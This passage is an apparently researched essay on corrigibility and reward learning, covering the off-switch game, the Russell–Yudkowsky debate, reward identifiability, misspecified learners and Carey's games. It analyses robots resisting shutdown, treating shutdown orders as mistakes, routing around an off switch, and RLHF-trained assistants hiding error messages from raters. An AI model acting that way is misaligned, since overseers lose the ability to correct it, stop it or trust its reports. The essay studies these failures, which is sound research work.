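Once the true goal is on the robot's list of possible goals, a refusal to shut down looks much less alarming. The robot refuses because it expects the owner to be worse off if it stops. If it is right, the owner benefits from the refusal, and a more capable machine should be wrong less often. A comment under the essay on information gain uses the phrase "aligned but not corrigible" for a machine that has solved the difficulties of learning what people want and won't let them turn it off. The commenter seems to find this acceptable.

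A fully informed machine need not even refuse. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine which already knows what the person wants will still shut down whenever an attentive person would ask it to, under these conditions:

- the machine is able to bring about its own shutdown;
- the person never asks for shutdown when carrying on would be better;
- the machine knows everything that the person has observed.

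Under these conditions, a request to stop is always a good idea, and a machine with the right goal would stop anyway. Learning everything about the goal therefore isn't dangerous in itself. But the conditions are hard to meet, because real people sometimes press the button for no good reason and often have information the machine lacks.

The weak point in this defence is the claim that capable machines make fewer mistakes. That is plausible for mistakes about facts, but a robot that began with the meadow at zero has not misread any evidence. It is reasoning perfectly from its starting assumptions, so making it more capable would only help it plant flowers more efficiently. A machine can also be capable without being accurate, because developers choose models largely for what they can get done, and this doesn't always require well-judged beliefs.

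### Asking before watching

Russell also argued that the sixth option fails on the off-switch game's own terms. Staying on to observe is an action like any other, so the machine should announce it and give the person a chance to object, unless it is already certain what the person will decide. If watching is guaranteed to be harmless, it is hard to see a problem with it. If it might do harm, for instance because the machine is blocking a railway line, the machine should ask first.

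This is a good reply to the simplest version of the argument, in which the machine resists first and considers the owner's opinion later. But the exception for certainty is broader than it seems. Under both goals left on the gardener's list, the sixth option is worth 95 and shutdown is worth 60, so the robot is certain that a clear-thinking owner would agree to the sixth option. By the off-switch theorem, its incentive to ask is exactly zero, and any chance of a wrong answer makes the incentive negative. The robot would reason the same way, and with the same certainty, if the owner wanted a meadow that was not on its list.

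There are better reasons to think that the machine might stop. One is that people would probably repair it and switch it back on rather than manage without it. If the gardener expects its owner to correct its goal in an afternoon and restart it, with a loss of 3 points, shutdown is worth 97, more than the sixth option. This holds as long as the machine expects the repair to bring it closer to the right goal. If it has already settled on flowers, it would see its owner's plan to reprogram it to protect orchids as introducing an error.

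People might also care about being obeyed for its own sake, and a good learner would notice. If the robot gardener learned that its owner would lose 40 points by being ignored, the sixth option would drop from 95 to 55, and the robot would shut down even though it was sure it knew best. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. The dog still wants to eat it, but has a separate preference about what to do *when asked*. A machine could in principle learn a preference like this from people. But it would have to learn it correctly, with enough weight to outweigh its other preferences when the stakes are high, so this defence also depends on the learning having gone well.

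### How wrong could the final goal be?

Nobody expects the learned goal to be perfect, so the effect of a small error matters. Russell suggested that a machine whose goal differed from the true one by 0.1 percent would still give people at least 99.9 percent of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would get without the machine.

For one kind of error this is about right. Suppose the learned reward U′ never differs from the true reward U* by more than ε on any outcome. Let o′ be the outcome that the machine picks because it is best by U′, and let o* be the outcome that is truly best. Then

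U*(o′) ≥ U′(o′) − ε ≥ U′(o*) − ε ≥ U*(o*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because the machine prefers o′ to o*. If the best outcome is worth 100 and ε is 0.1, people lose at most 0.2 points.

A goal can also be nearly right in that it takes account of 999 things people care about and leaves out one, but then no such bound applies. A gardener that weighs everything except the water level in the well might drain the well for slightly better flowers, because nothing in its score counts against this. The robots that learned from orders ran the same risk when their lists of features were incomplete. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that such a robot can end up "confidently wrong", and advised letting a machine decide whether to obey only where its designers have good reason to think they identified everything relevant, as they may with a self-driving car. Elsewhere the machine should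 defer, at least for a long initial period.

Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic than Russell. In the exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that any learning rule anyone then knew how to state would, once further evidence was no longer worth collecting, end up with an average goal so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. The main evidence for this is that, according to Arbital, critics had immediately found fatal flaws in every formal proposal for such a rule up to 2017. That is a reason to worry, but it doesn't prove the claim or show how wrong a decent attempt would be.

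There is some reason to expect the worst errors to be rare. A machine that learns from people will see overwhelming evidence that they don't want to be killed. It also has a strong incentive to be thorough. A machine might expect to be useful for a billion years and see more than a one in a million chance that learning one more fact about human wishes would double the value of everything it does. It should then be willing to spend a thousand years learning that fact, since this would take only a millionth of its time. On this view, a well-designed assistant would stop deferring only after an extremely long and careful education.

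This argument depends heavily on the machine being well-designed. A thousand extra years of evidence will not help a machine that misinterprets it, and a small error in its model of how human behaviour reflects human wishes might be enough to cause that. People who find the incentive to keep learning persuasive can still accept that the safety margin is narrow, particularly as nobody could switch the machine off if the margin proved too small.

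Even a badly wrong goal need not lead to disaster. Arbital itself lists cases where it wouldn't lead to conflict. The machine's goal and the true goal might have the same best outcome, or the machine might care only about a limited task and leave the rest of the world alone. It might also judge that it would lose more than it gained by fighting. Thorstad argues that the usual argument for catastrophic shutdown resistance leaves out such possibilities. Staying switched on is useful for many goals, but a machine will normally have several goals at once, and if human welfare is among them, a catastrophe would badly set back that goal. Even if a machine would resist shutdown, concluding that it would destroy humanity in the process requires further assumptions about what its goals are and how much each of them counts.

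Thorstad's criticism is fair. MIRI does make the further assumption when it claims that the final goal will be very far from the right one, and this claim is the part of its case that needs the most support. Someone who doubts it can accept all the reasoning about the sixth option and still not expect a catastrophe. They should probably expect some smaller harms, such as a robot ruining a meadow and ignoring the person shouting at it to stop.

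### Is uncertainty any use as a fallback?

Designers want a machine to accept correction mainly because they suspect they will make some mistake in specifying how it should learn, and they want to be able to fix it afterwards. If the learning procedure reliably ended at the right goal, they would not need this ability, as Arbital acknowledges. But if the procedure is faulty, a machine that defers only because it is uncertain will eventually learn enough from that procedure to stop deferring. So even if the machine starts out uncertain about its goal, designers still have to find a procedure that gives the right answer once the machine has learned all it can. This seems to me the most durable part of MIRI's argument, since it holds whether the final error is large or small.

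Russell objected that critics undervalue the progress already made, since writing down a method for learning human values is far easier than writing down the values themselves. Suppose someone asks you for the square root of a number with a trillion digits, and you write a square-root algorithm and prove it correct. Nobody would complain that you had only moved the problem up a level. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule is probably much simpler than the values it would learn. He counted this as progress towards what MIRI calls a sovereign, a machine so good that nobody would need to stop or redirect it, but not towards a machine that people can stop. He wrote that if the designers left out a line of code, the machine would not let them put it back.

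That remark applies to the learning rule as well as the goal. An assistance-game machine lets people correct its beliefs about what they want, because it treats whatever they do as evidence. It does not let them correct its prior or its assumptions for interpreting that evidence in the same way, because by its present standards a different prior would lead it to worse conclusions. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* called this "object-level corrigibility" and said that ideally we would want a machine open to correction at every level.

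This is also a problem for the more modest hope that uncertainty could serve as a stopgap. The point at which a machine has learned all it can may be a long way off, and cognitive scientists might meanwhile keep improving their models of how people choose and err, so that at each stage machines have a model good enough for the power they have. A co-author of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* thought it "categorically impossible" to remove every error from such models without fully simulating human minds. A stopgap could work with imperfect models, but only if each generation of machines let people replace an outdated model of human behaviour with a better one. A machine confident in its old model has a reason to resist, so people would have to replace the model early or rely on something other than the machine's uncertainty.

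Much of this may not apply to the AI systems people actually use. MIRI also objected in the exchange that nobody knows how to give a modern neural network an uncertain goal. Training adjusts the network until it scores well, and whatever reasoning it then uses is a by-product. Two networks could behave equally well in training even if only one considered what people might want. Russell replied that this is true of deep learning but not of all AI, since some programs search explicitly for ways to reach a stated goal, and future systems may combine the two approaches. Yudkowsky accepted this for clearly defined goals in artificial environments such as board games. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) similarly notes that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that is already trying to do what the person wants, and getting a machine to try is an unsolved problem.

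Russell and Yudkowsky both expect a machine with a fixed goal to resist being switched off, and neither thinks this resistance would matter much if the goal were right. As Astral Codex Ten observed, they disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong picture of what people want that nobody can correct. That depends on how much the machine could learn from even unlimited human feedback, and on what it assumes about the people giving the feedback.

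## Can enough feedback settle what people want?

A learner could have unlimited feedback, reason perfectly and understand the person giving it, and still be unable to tell what that person wants. This happens when two different rewards would lead the person to give the same feedback. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited evidence would single it out.

Many reward functions make the same observed behaviour optimal, a problem that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), one of the first papers on the subject, calls "degeneracy". These functions always include the one that is zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal, including the one the person followed.

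### What a detour reveals

Suppose the coffee robot knows that delivered coffee is worth 10 points to its owner, but not how many points to subtract for each minute of waiting (t) or for crossing the rug (r). The true values are t = 1 and r = 4. Crossing the rug scores 10 − t − r and going round it scores 10 − 2t, so the detour is optimal whenever r is at least as large as t. An owner who always acts optimally and always goes round has therefore shown only that crossing the rug is at least as bad as waiting an extra minute. A rug penalty of 400 would fit the owner's behaviour equally well, and so would t = r = 0.

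In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) define an observed policy's *consistent reward set* as the rewards that make it optimal. They point out that a machine can learn a reward from this set and still misbehave. For example, if t = r = 0, the detour and walking across the rug are both optimal, so the robot has no reason to copy its owner.

Ng and Russell suggested rules for choosing among the candidate rewards. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they preferred rewards that are small and mostly zero, and that make the demonstrated behaviour beat the alternatives by a wide margin. If the rug cost r and the time cost t must both lie between 0 and 10, the margin r − t is widest at r = 10 and t = 0. The robot would then behave well in this house, but in a mansion it would take an hour's detour to avoid a rug, because t = 0 makes it ignore how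 long its owner waits. The rule selects one answer but provides no evidence that the answer is right.

A zero reward can explain the owner's detours only if the owner always acts optimally and may break ties in any way. A Boltzmann-rational owner with zero reward would take each route half the time, so regular detours rule out a zero reward. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the popular zero-reward example gives the false impression that rewards are never identifiable.

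The owner's occasional mistakes are informative. If the owner goes round 95 percent of the time, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 puts the advantage of the detour, r − t, at about 3 points. That fits t = 1 and r = 4, but also t = 2 and r = 5. If the robot also watches the same owner in a second house, where the way round takes three minutes, the advantage there is r − 2t. The owner goes round 88 percent of the time in that house, which makes the advantage about 2 points. Only t = 1 and r = 4 fit both houses. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove more generally that, for a demonstrator who errs in roughly this way, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

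### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some ambiguity doesn't matter. If the robot doubles every number, crossing is worth 10 and going round 16, and it still goes round.

A less obvious harmless change is *potential shaping*. Give each place a number Φ, then add the number of the place the robot enters and subtract the number of the place it leaves:

R′ = R + γ · Φ(next place) − Φ(current place),

where γ is the discount factor. Let Φ be 7 for the hallway, 3 for the rug and 0 for the kitchen and the study, and ignore discounting. Going round now earns a bonus of 7 on entering the hallway and loses it on leaving. Crossing gains and loses 3. The totals are still 8 and 5. If a designer added the bonus and forgot the matching charge, the robot could step in and out of the hallway forever and never deliver the coffee. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999)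 shows that any change beyond scaling and shaping can make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

As an example of harmful ambiguity, suppose the rug is in the sitting room and the robot has two possible explanations for its owner's detours. Under reward A, the owner minds stains on the rug. Under reward B, the owner wants nobody walking through the sitting room, perhaps because a baby sleeps there. The penalty is 4 points under either reward, and somebody then moves the rug to the hallway.

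| Route | Reward A (rug) | Reward B (sitting room) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move: sitting room | 5 | 5 |
| Before the move: hallway | 8 | 8 |
| After the move: sitting room | 9 | 5 |
| After the move: hallway | 4 | 8 |

Before the move, the two rewards agree on every route, so no number of demonstrations or comparisons in that house could distinguish them. If A is the true reward and the robot has learned B, then after the move it will carry coffee over the rug on every trip and lose 5 points each time.

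A robot that kept a full posterior would do better. If it began by giving A and B equal probability, it would still do so after a thousand trips. When the rug moved, its expected score would be 7 points from the sitting room, 6 from the hallway and 8.5 if it asked its owner first, so it would ask. A reward model is a single estimate, so it would use whichever explanation its training happened to favour.

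### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would remain uncertain after unlimited feedback of various kinds, provided the learner has the right model of the person. Their main results are roughly these:

| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | What stays open |
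|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions best wherever the person goes |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping; how an action's reward is divided among its possible results; situations nobody can reach |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole episodes | Some potential shaping; situations nobody can reach |
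| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Steps that cannot happen; scaling; in some environments, much else that keeps the same ranking |

Whether a gap matters depends on how the machine will use the reward. If it will only use the reward to find a best policy for the environment it learned in, all of these kinds of evidence are enough except error-free comparisons.

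A rater who never errs is less informative than a Boltzmann-rational one. Someone who always picks the better option reveals only the order of the options, whereas a Boltzmann-rational rater's error rate also reveals how far apart they are. Suppose the owner ranks hot coffee above lukewarm coffee and lukewarm coffee above a spill. The robot can't tell from this ranking whether to hurry, with a 10 percent risk of a spill, or to go slowly and arrive with lukewarm coffee. If hot coffee is worth 10 and a spill −10, hurrying is worth 8 on average, so the robot should hurry if lukewarm coffee is worth 0 but go slowly if it is worth 9. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the advantage of the rater who errs depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

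The gap about how a reward is divided among an action's possible results can be serious, though it looks technical. The 4-point rug penalty could be an average: one crossing in ten ends in a spill, which loses 40 points, and the others lose nothing. Another reward function gives 50 points for a spill and takes away 10 for a clean crossing. Its average is also −4 (0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 10), so an owner who preferred spills would take exactly the same routes.

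If the robot is then given a wobblier cup that spills twice as often, the true average penalty rises to 8, which makes crossing worth 1 point. Under the strange reward, the average becomes 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = +2, and crossing seems to be worth 11. The robot starts to cross the rug and loses 7 points a trip, because it learned from flawless demonstrations with a different cup.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. If an action's effects differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any value, some reward fits all the old demonstrations and gives the action that value in the new environment. The result requires rewards that can depend on an action's outcome, and it applies to any feedback that can be calculated from the long-run value of each action, including demonstrations. Comparing a video of a spill with a video of a clean crossing would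 expose the strange reward. But people can't compare situations that never arise in training, such as a rug in the hallway.

Keeping the same best policy may also be too weak a requirement, because reinforcement learning often finds only a decent policy. It would be safer to require the learned reward to rank *all* policies in the right order. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and how reward is divided among an action's possible results. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this theorem to measure the distance between rewards.

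### When nobody knows how the person errs

So far the robot has known that its owner is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If it has to learn β as well, the ambiguity becomes much worse. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of β and the reward, and

β · r(c) = (−β) · (−r(c)).

An owner who dislikes stains and usually does what is best therefore behaves, in every house, exactly like an owner who loves stains and usually does what is worst, so observing a thousand more houses would not distinguish them. The robot rules out the second owner only because its designers assumed that β is positive.

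Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Behaviour reveals only the resulting policy, p(R). A learner that knows this policy perfectly can predict everything the person will ever do, but it still has to separate what they want from how they go wrong. The policy alone can't settle this, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into that policy.

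Most of these pairs are absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and give four pairs that explain the owner's detours:

- the owner wants nothing at all, and the planner produces the owner's actual behaviour whatever the reward is;
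- the owner gets a point for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- the owner *loses* a point for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward;
- the owner wants the exact opposite of what a sensible observer would conclude, and the planner is reversed to match.

No pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. The first three pairs consist of little more than the policy and a line or two of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can get. The last adds only two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so it is almost as simple. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem.

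Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture the remaining step, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each of their biases is. Researchers have found, for example, that thinking about the last digits of their social security number affects what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A full account would have to settle these questions, which takes information that the behaviour alone doesn't contain. The conjecture is plausible, but the reversed pair is a serious problem even if it is false, because preferring simplicity would still leave the robot unable to tell a goal from its opposite.

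The potential regret is large. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other −1, and the machine doesn't know which is which. Choosing the wrong one gives a regret of 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin reduces the expected regret to 1, and no policy can guarantee less. In general, whatever a machine does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour gives it a regret of at least half the largest possible.

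### What would narrow the set

People work out each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, because no amount of observation could supply them, and hope that a small number would be enough. For instance, one could first assume that a person is Boltzmann-rational, then adjust the model of their planning to fit their behaviour.

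Even a modest assumption can help a lot. If the designers tell the robot that its owner doesn't want to be scalded, it can rule out the wholesale reversal, which implies that the owner does. An owner who acts sensibly about scalding and perversely about rugs would still fit the evidence, but describing such a person takes a longer program. Once an assumption has ruled out the reversal, a preference for simplicity may become useful again. The absurd pairs show that some of what a machine "learns" about people's wishes must come from its designers, not that reward learning is hopeless.

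Another possibility is to look at how a person makes a decision as well as what they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, though Bob is playing as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that she will. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could see whether she was using the cards or Bob's behaviour. But we would have to know what the parts of the procedure represented, which is much harder with a brain than with a program whose variables have descriptive names.

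Watching Alice play a hand in which she already knows Bob's cards would be easier, and would probably settle the matter for a human observer, because the observer already assumes that Alice tends to act in ways that get her what she wants.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

More feedback also doesn't help if the person giving it can't see the relevant facts. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues study raters who see only part of an AI system's work. In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees a log. The assistant can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log.

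Suppose that skipping an installation is worth 0 to the user, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user will waste time finding the problem. A rater who sees nothing in the log thinks it 80 percent likely that the assistant skipped the step and 20 percent likely that it hid a failure. The average is −1.2, so the rater prefers the empty log to a visible error, and ordinary RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its failures. A rater suspicious enough to think a hidden failure more than about 83 percent likely would prefer the visible error, which would prevent this.

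But suspicion can cause the reverse problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log, and a rater who doubts that the assistant did anything will reward it for printing long, tedious proof. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*: the assistant gives up true reward to correct the rater's low opinion. In *deceptive inflation*, it looks better by making the rater overestimate the result. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and RLHF chooses a policy that is worse than the truly best one, that policy must show overjustification, deceptive inflation, or both.

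The obvious repair is to tell the learner what the rater can see and what they conclude from it. Lang and colleagues show that even a perfect model of the rater may leave the reward open. A rater judges each observation by the average value of everything that might have produced it. If G is the true total reward for each course of events, the learner can narrow it down only to

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is any constant and G′ is any possible reward whose average, according to the rater's beliefs, is zero for every observation.

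A successful installation, for example, produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it was, and that success is worth 6 points with errors visible and 1 point with errors hidden. The average is 5.5 points, the same as if success were worth nothing with errors visible and 55 points with errors hidden. The rater would give identical feedback in both cases, but in the second case the assistant should always hide errors. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity concerns what the user wants.

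In four small simulations with an artificial rater, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A learner with a correct model of the rater found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also prove that when there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the model of the rater lead to only small errors in the learned reward. Occasionally paying for a rater to see everything might remove some of the ambiguity, and so might letting raters ask the AI system about what they missed, if they could rely on its answers.

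### A shape nobody can ask for

Ambiguity can also take away a person's control while they are standing next to the robot. In a block-building example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. One shape, an L, needs another block on top and one at the side. The other, lower shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The person places the third block and the robot places the last.

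The robot interprets the person's move as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would, as the move of an expert working alone. An expert who wants the low shape must place a block at the side. One who wants an L could start with either block, so places it at the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the low shape is b, its probability after seeing a block at the side is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

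With b = 0.3 this is 0.46, so the robot still rates an L as more likely and puts the last block on top, which makes an L. If the person puts their block on top, the robot is certain they want an L and completes it at the side. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the L is more than two-thirds, a person who wants the low shape has no move that will get it. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already describes a perfectly rational expert.

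This is the weakness of inverse reinforcement learning that led researchers to assistance games: the robot treats the person as though they were alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is for the robot to reason in stages:

1. An expert working alone would place blocks as described above.
2. A simple robot would interpret the moves in that way, and would sometimes choose the worse response.
3. A person who understood the simple robot would choose moves to guide it. Someone who wanted an L would put the block on top, because this leaves the robot in no doubt. Someone who wanted the low shape would put it at the side.
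4. The real robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the low shape.

The person can now get either shape from any starting belief short of certainty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in what they call *action-separable* games. In these games, each goal has moves that a person with any other goal would avoid, and someone with that goal loses nothing by making them. In the block game, someone who wants an L loses nothing by starting with the top block.

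The proof applies to perfectly rational players, and real people may be less precise. If a robot starts out 99 percent sure that the person wants an L, and assumes that the simple robot in stage 2 has β = 1, the paper's formulas imply that a person who does want an L gains less than 0.02 points by starting with the top block. A finished shape is worth 2 points. For a block at the side to change the robot's mind, the robot must assume that people notice this small difference and act on it about 99 times in 100.

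Other researchers have objected that this kind of interpretation goes wrong if the person isn't trying to send a signal. For a rough comparison using the block game, suppose 70 percent of people want an L and place their block without thinking about the robot. The ordinary robot always builds an L, so it fails the 30 percent who want the low shape. The robot that looks for signals satisfies all of those people but fails half of those who want an L, which is 35 percent of everyone. If 90 percent want an L, the ordinary robot fails 10 percent of people and the robot that looks for signals fails 45 percent.

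Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control over the result, whether or not its model of them is accurate. Someone who gets the wrong shape from it can put the block on top next time. With the ordinary robot, someone who wants the low shape will never get it unless the robot's starting belief changes.

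## How can a learner become certain of the wrong goal?

A learner that understands people correctly may still run out of evidence before it can tell which of several goals a person has. If the learner has a mistaken idea of how people behave, the evidence can instead point clearly to the wrong goal, and every new observation makes the learner more confident in it.

Suppose a person prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. The shop keeps vanilla by the door and chocolate at the far end, so the person takes vanilla 70 percent of the time. A robot that will soon do the shopping watches to infer which flavour the person prefers. It gives each flavour a prior probability of one half and assumes that people take their favourite 80 percent of the time, however far away it is.

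In 20 trips, the person takes vanilla 14 times and chocolate 6 times. By the robot's assumption, a vanilla lover is four times as likely as a chocolate lover to take vanilla (0.8 / 0.2), so each tub of vanilla multiplies the odds on vanilla by four, and each tub of chocolate divides them by four. The odds end up at

4¹⁴ / 4⁶ = 4⁸ = 65,536 to 1 in favour of vanilla.

The robot's arithmetic is right, and nothing in the data looks odd. The robot expected a vanilla lover to take about 16 tubs of vanilla, and such a person would take 14 or fewer roughly one time in five.

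### The closest candidate wins

A posterior compares the candidates only with each other. If they are all wrong, one of them will usually still be less wrong than the rest, and it will collect nearly all the probability. Statisticians trace this result to a 1966 paper by Robert Berk. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the candidate whose predictions are closest to what really happens, where "closest" means having the smallest *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

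D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x)).

Here p(x) is how often outcome x occurs and q(x) is the probability the candidate gives it. The divergence is zero if the candidate's predictions are exactly right and positive otherwise. It measures how much each observation counts against the candidate, on average, compared with a perfect prediction.

| Candidate | Predicted share of vanilla | Real share | Divergence |
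|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla is the favourite | 80% | 70% | 0.03 |
| Chocolate is the favourite | 20% | 70% | 0.58 |

Because the gap is 0.55, an average trip multiplies the robot's odds on vanilla by e^0.55, or about 1.7, so more trips make it more certain of the wrong answer.

When the learner's model is right, the true candidate has a divergence of zero and the posterior settles on it, which is why Bayesian learning usually works. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, study what happens when the prior excludes the truth. The posterior then gathers around the nearest points that the prior allows. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that this requires some further conditions.

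The posterior may never settle if two candidates are equally close to the truth. This happens if the person takes vanilla exactly half the time, and the robot ought to stay undecided. But each choice multiplies the odds by four in favour of the flavour chosen, so a small run of luck can make the robot nearly certain. After 100 trips, there is more than a one in three chance that it will put the odds at a million to one or higher for one flavour or the other. A narrow posterior therefore shows only that one candidate is much more probable than its rivals under the learner's assumptions.

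Making the assumptions more flexible helps only if the designers relax the right one. Suppose they let the robot learn how often people take their favourite, instead of fixing this at 80 percent. The robot will find that a vanilla lover who takes vanilla 70 percent of the time fits the data perfectly. A chocolate lover who often settles for whatever is nearest would fit just as well, but the robot can consider that possibility only if the designers include it. If they did, the robot would be unsure which flavour the person prefers, instead of wrongly certain, and someone could settle the question by swapping the freezers.

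### What a protest is worth

A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by a contributor to the essay, describes how a robot could explain away a correction. The robot brings home vanilla, and the person says they wanted chocolate. If the robot is already convinced that the person loves vanilla, it might decide that they have a bias against admitting to such a plain taste.

How far the protest moves the robot depends on what it assumes about protests:

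| The robot's assumption | Protests needed to overturn odds of 65,536 to 1 |
|---|---|
| People ask for their real favourite 99% of the time | 3 |
| People ask for their real favourite 80% of the time | more than 8 |
| 95% of chocolate lovers ask for chocolate, but so do 90% of vanilla lovers, out of embarrassment | more than 200 |

A confident learner can still be easy to correct if its designers have set it to treat a person's plain statement of what they want as much stronger evidence than their habits. This is a sensible precaution, though people sometimes say they want one thing and then choose another.

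The robot may not give the person a chance to protest. Suppose the right flavour is worth 1 point and the wrong one −1. In the off-switch game, a robot this sure of vanilla would wait for the person's approval only if it believed that the person answered wrongly less than once in about 65,000 answers. If it thinks people are wrong one time in five, it will buy vanilla without asking.

### A sign error and an off switch

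Designers can also make a mistake in the formula that turns what a machine learns into a score. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) responded to the off-switch game with a series of small games in which some robots have a faulty formula.

In Carey's games, a robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 point to a person, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. No robot allows for an error in its formula.

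| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever θ is, so the person gains nothing by teaching it about θ. In 5 percent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50 points. This lowers the average by 2.5 points. The person can gain at most 2 points in any other case, so they lose on average whatever orders they give.

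Suppose the person orders a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started on the risky course but before the harm is done. The robot decides whether to comply by working out what the order implies about θ. According to the faulty formula, carrying on is worth either 2 or 54, depending on θ, so a rational person would never order a shutdown. The robot's only explanation is that the person acted at random, which it assumes people do less than 1 percent of the time, so it treats the order as a mistake and carries on. The ice-cream robot would have given in after enough protests, but repeating the order makes no difference here because carrying on looks better under both values of θ.

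Next, suppose engineers hard-code the robot to shut down whenever the person orders it to. The person can now ask for the safe action every time, and order a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one instead. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1 point. A faulty one ignores the first order but has to obey the shutdown order, which earns 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, a net gain for the person, even though the faulty robots are as wrong about the reward as before.

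This works only if the robot has to pass the point where the person can stop it. Suppose another route leads to the same risky result without passing that point. The person might order a shutdown by accident, which would make a faulty robot give up something it values at 2 or 54 points. To avoid that small risk, the robot takes the other route, and the person again loses 50 points in 5 percent of cases.

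Carey tries two repairs. The engineers could give the robot 100 points for shutting down, but then working robots would shut down too and get no work done. Or they could use *utility indifference*, an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, and give the robot exactly as much for shutting down as it expects to earn by carrying on. But then a difference of 0.01 points can decide whether a person is able to stop a faulty robot, and it would be unwise to rely on so small a margin. If avoiding the button loses the robot 0.01 points, it goes past the button and the person can stop it. If avoiding the button gains it 0.01 points, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it goes round.

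Carey also found a flaw in the test that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot obeys a person's early orders and checks whether its model fits them. Suppose a programming error makes a robot treat two actions as one, and the robot always performs the worse one. The person keeps ordering the better action. The robot records each order under the shared label, so it predicts the orders perfectly and passes the test. If the better action is shutting down, passing the test allows the robot to ignore shutdown orders permanently.

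Critics can fairly object that Carey simply stipulates the faults, and that engineers would probably notice a reversed sign in testing. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that, as far as its writer knows, the researchers behind assistance games never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. The assistance-game theorems do require the robot to have the right posterior. But in these games, the fault that makes the switch necessary also makes the robot disregard it. Carey concludes that a machine needs a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that still works when the prior or the reward formula is wrong.

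### How much error is too much?

Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, so it matters a great deal whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the goal a learner infers. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which modelling errors a learner can tolerate if it has unlimited demonstrations.

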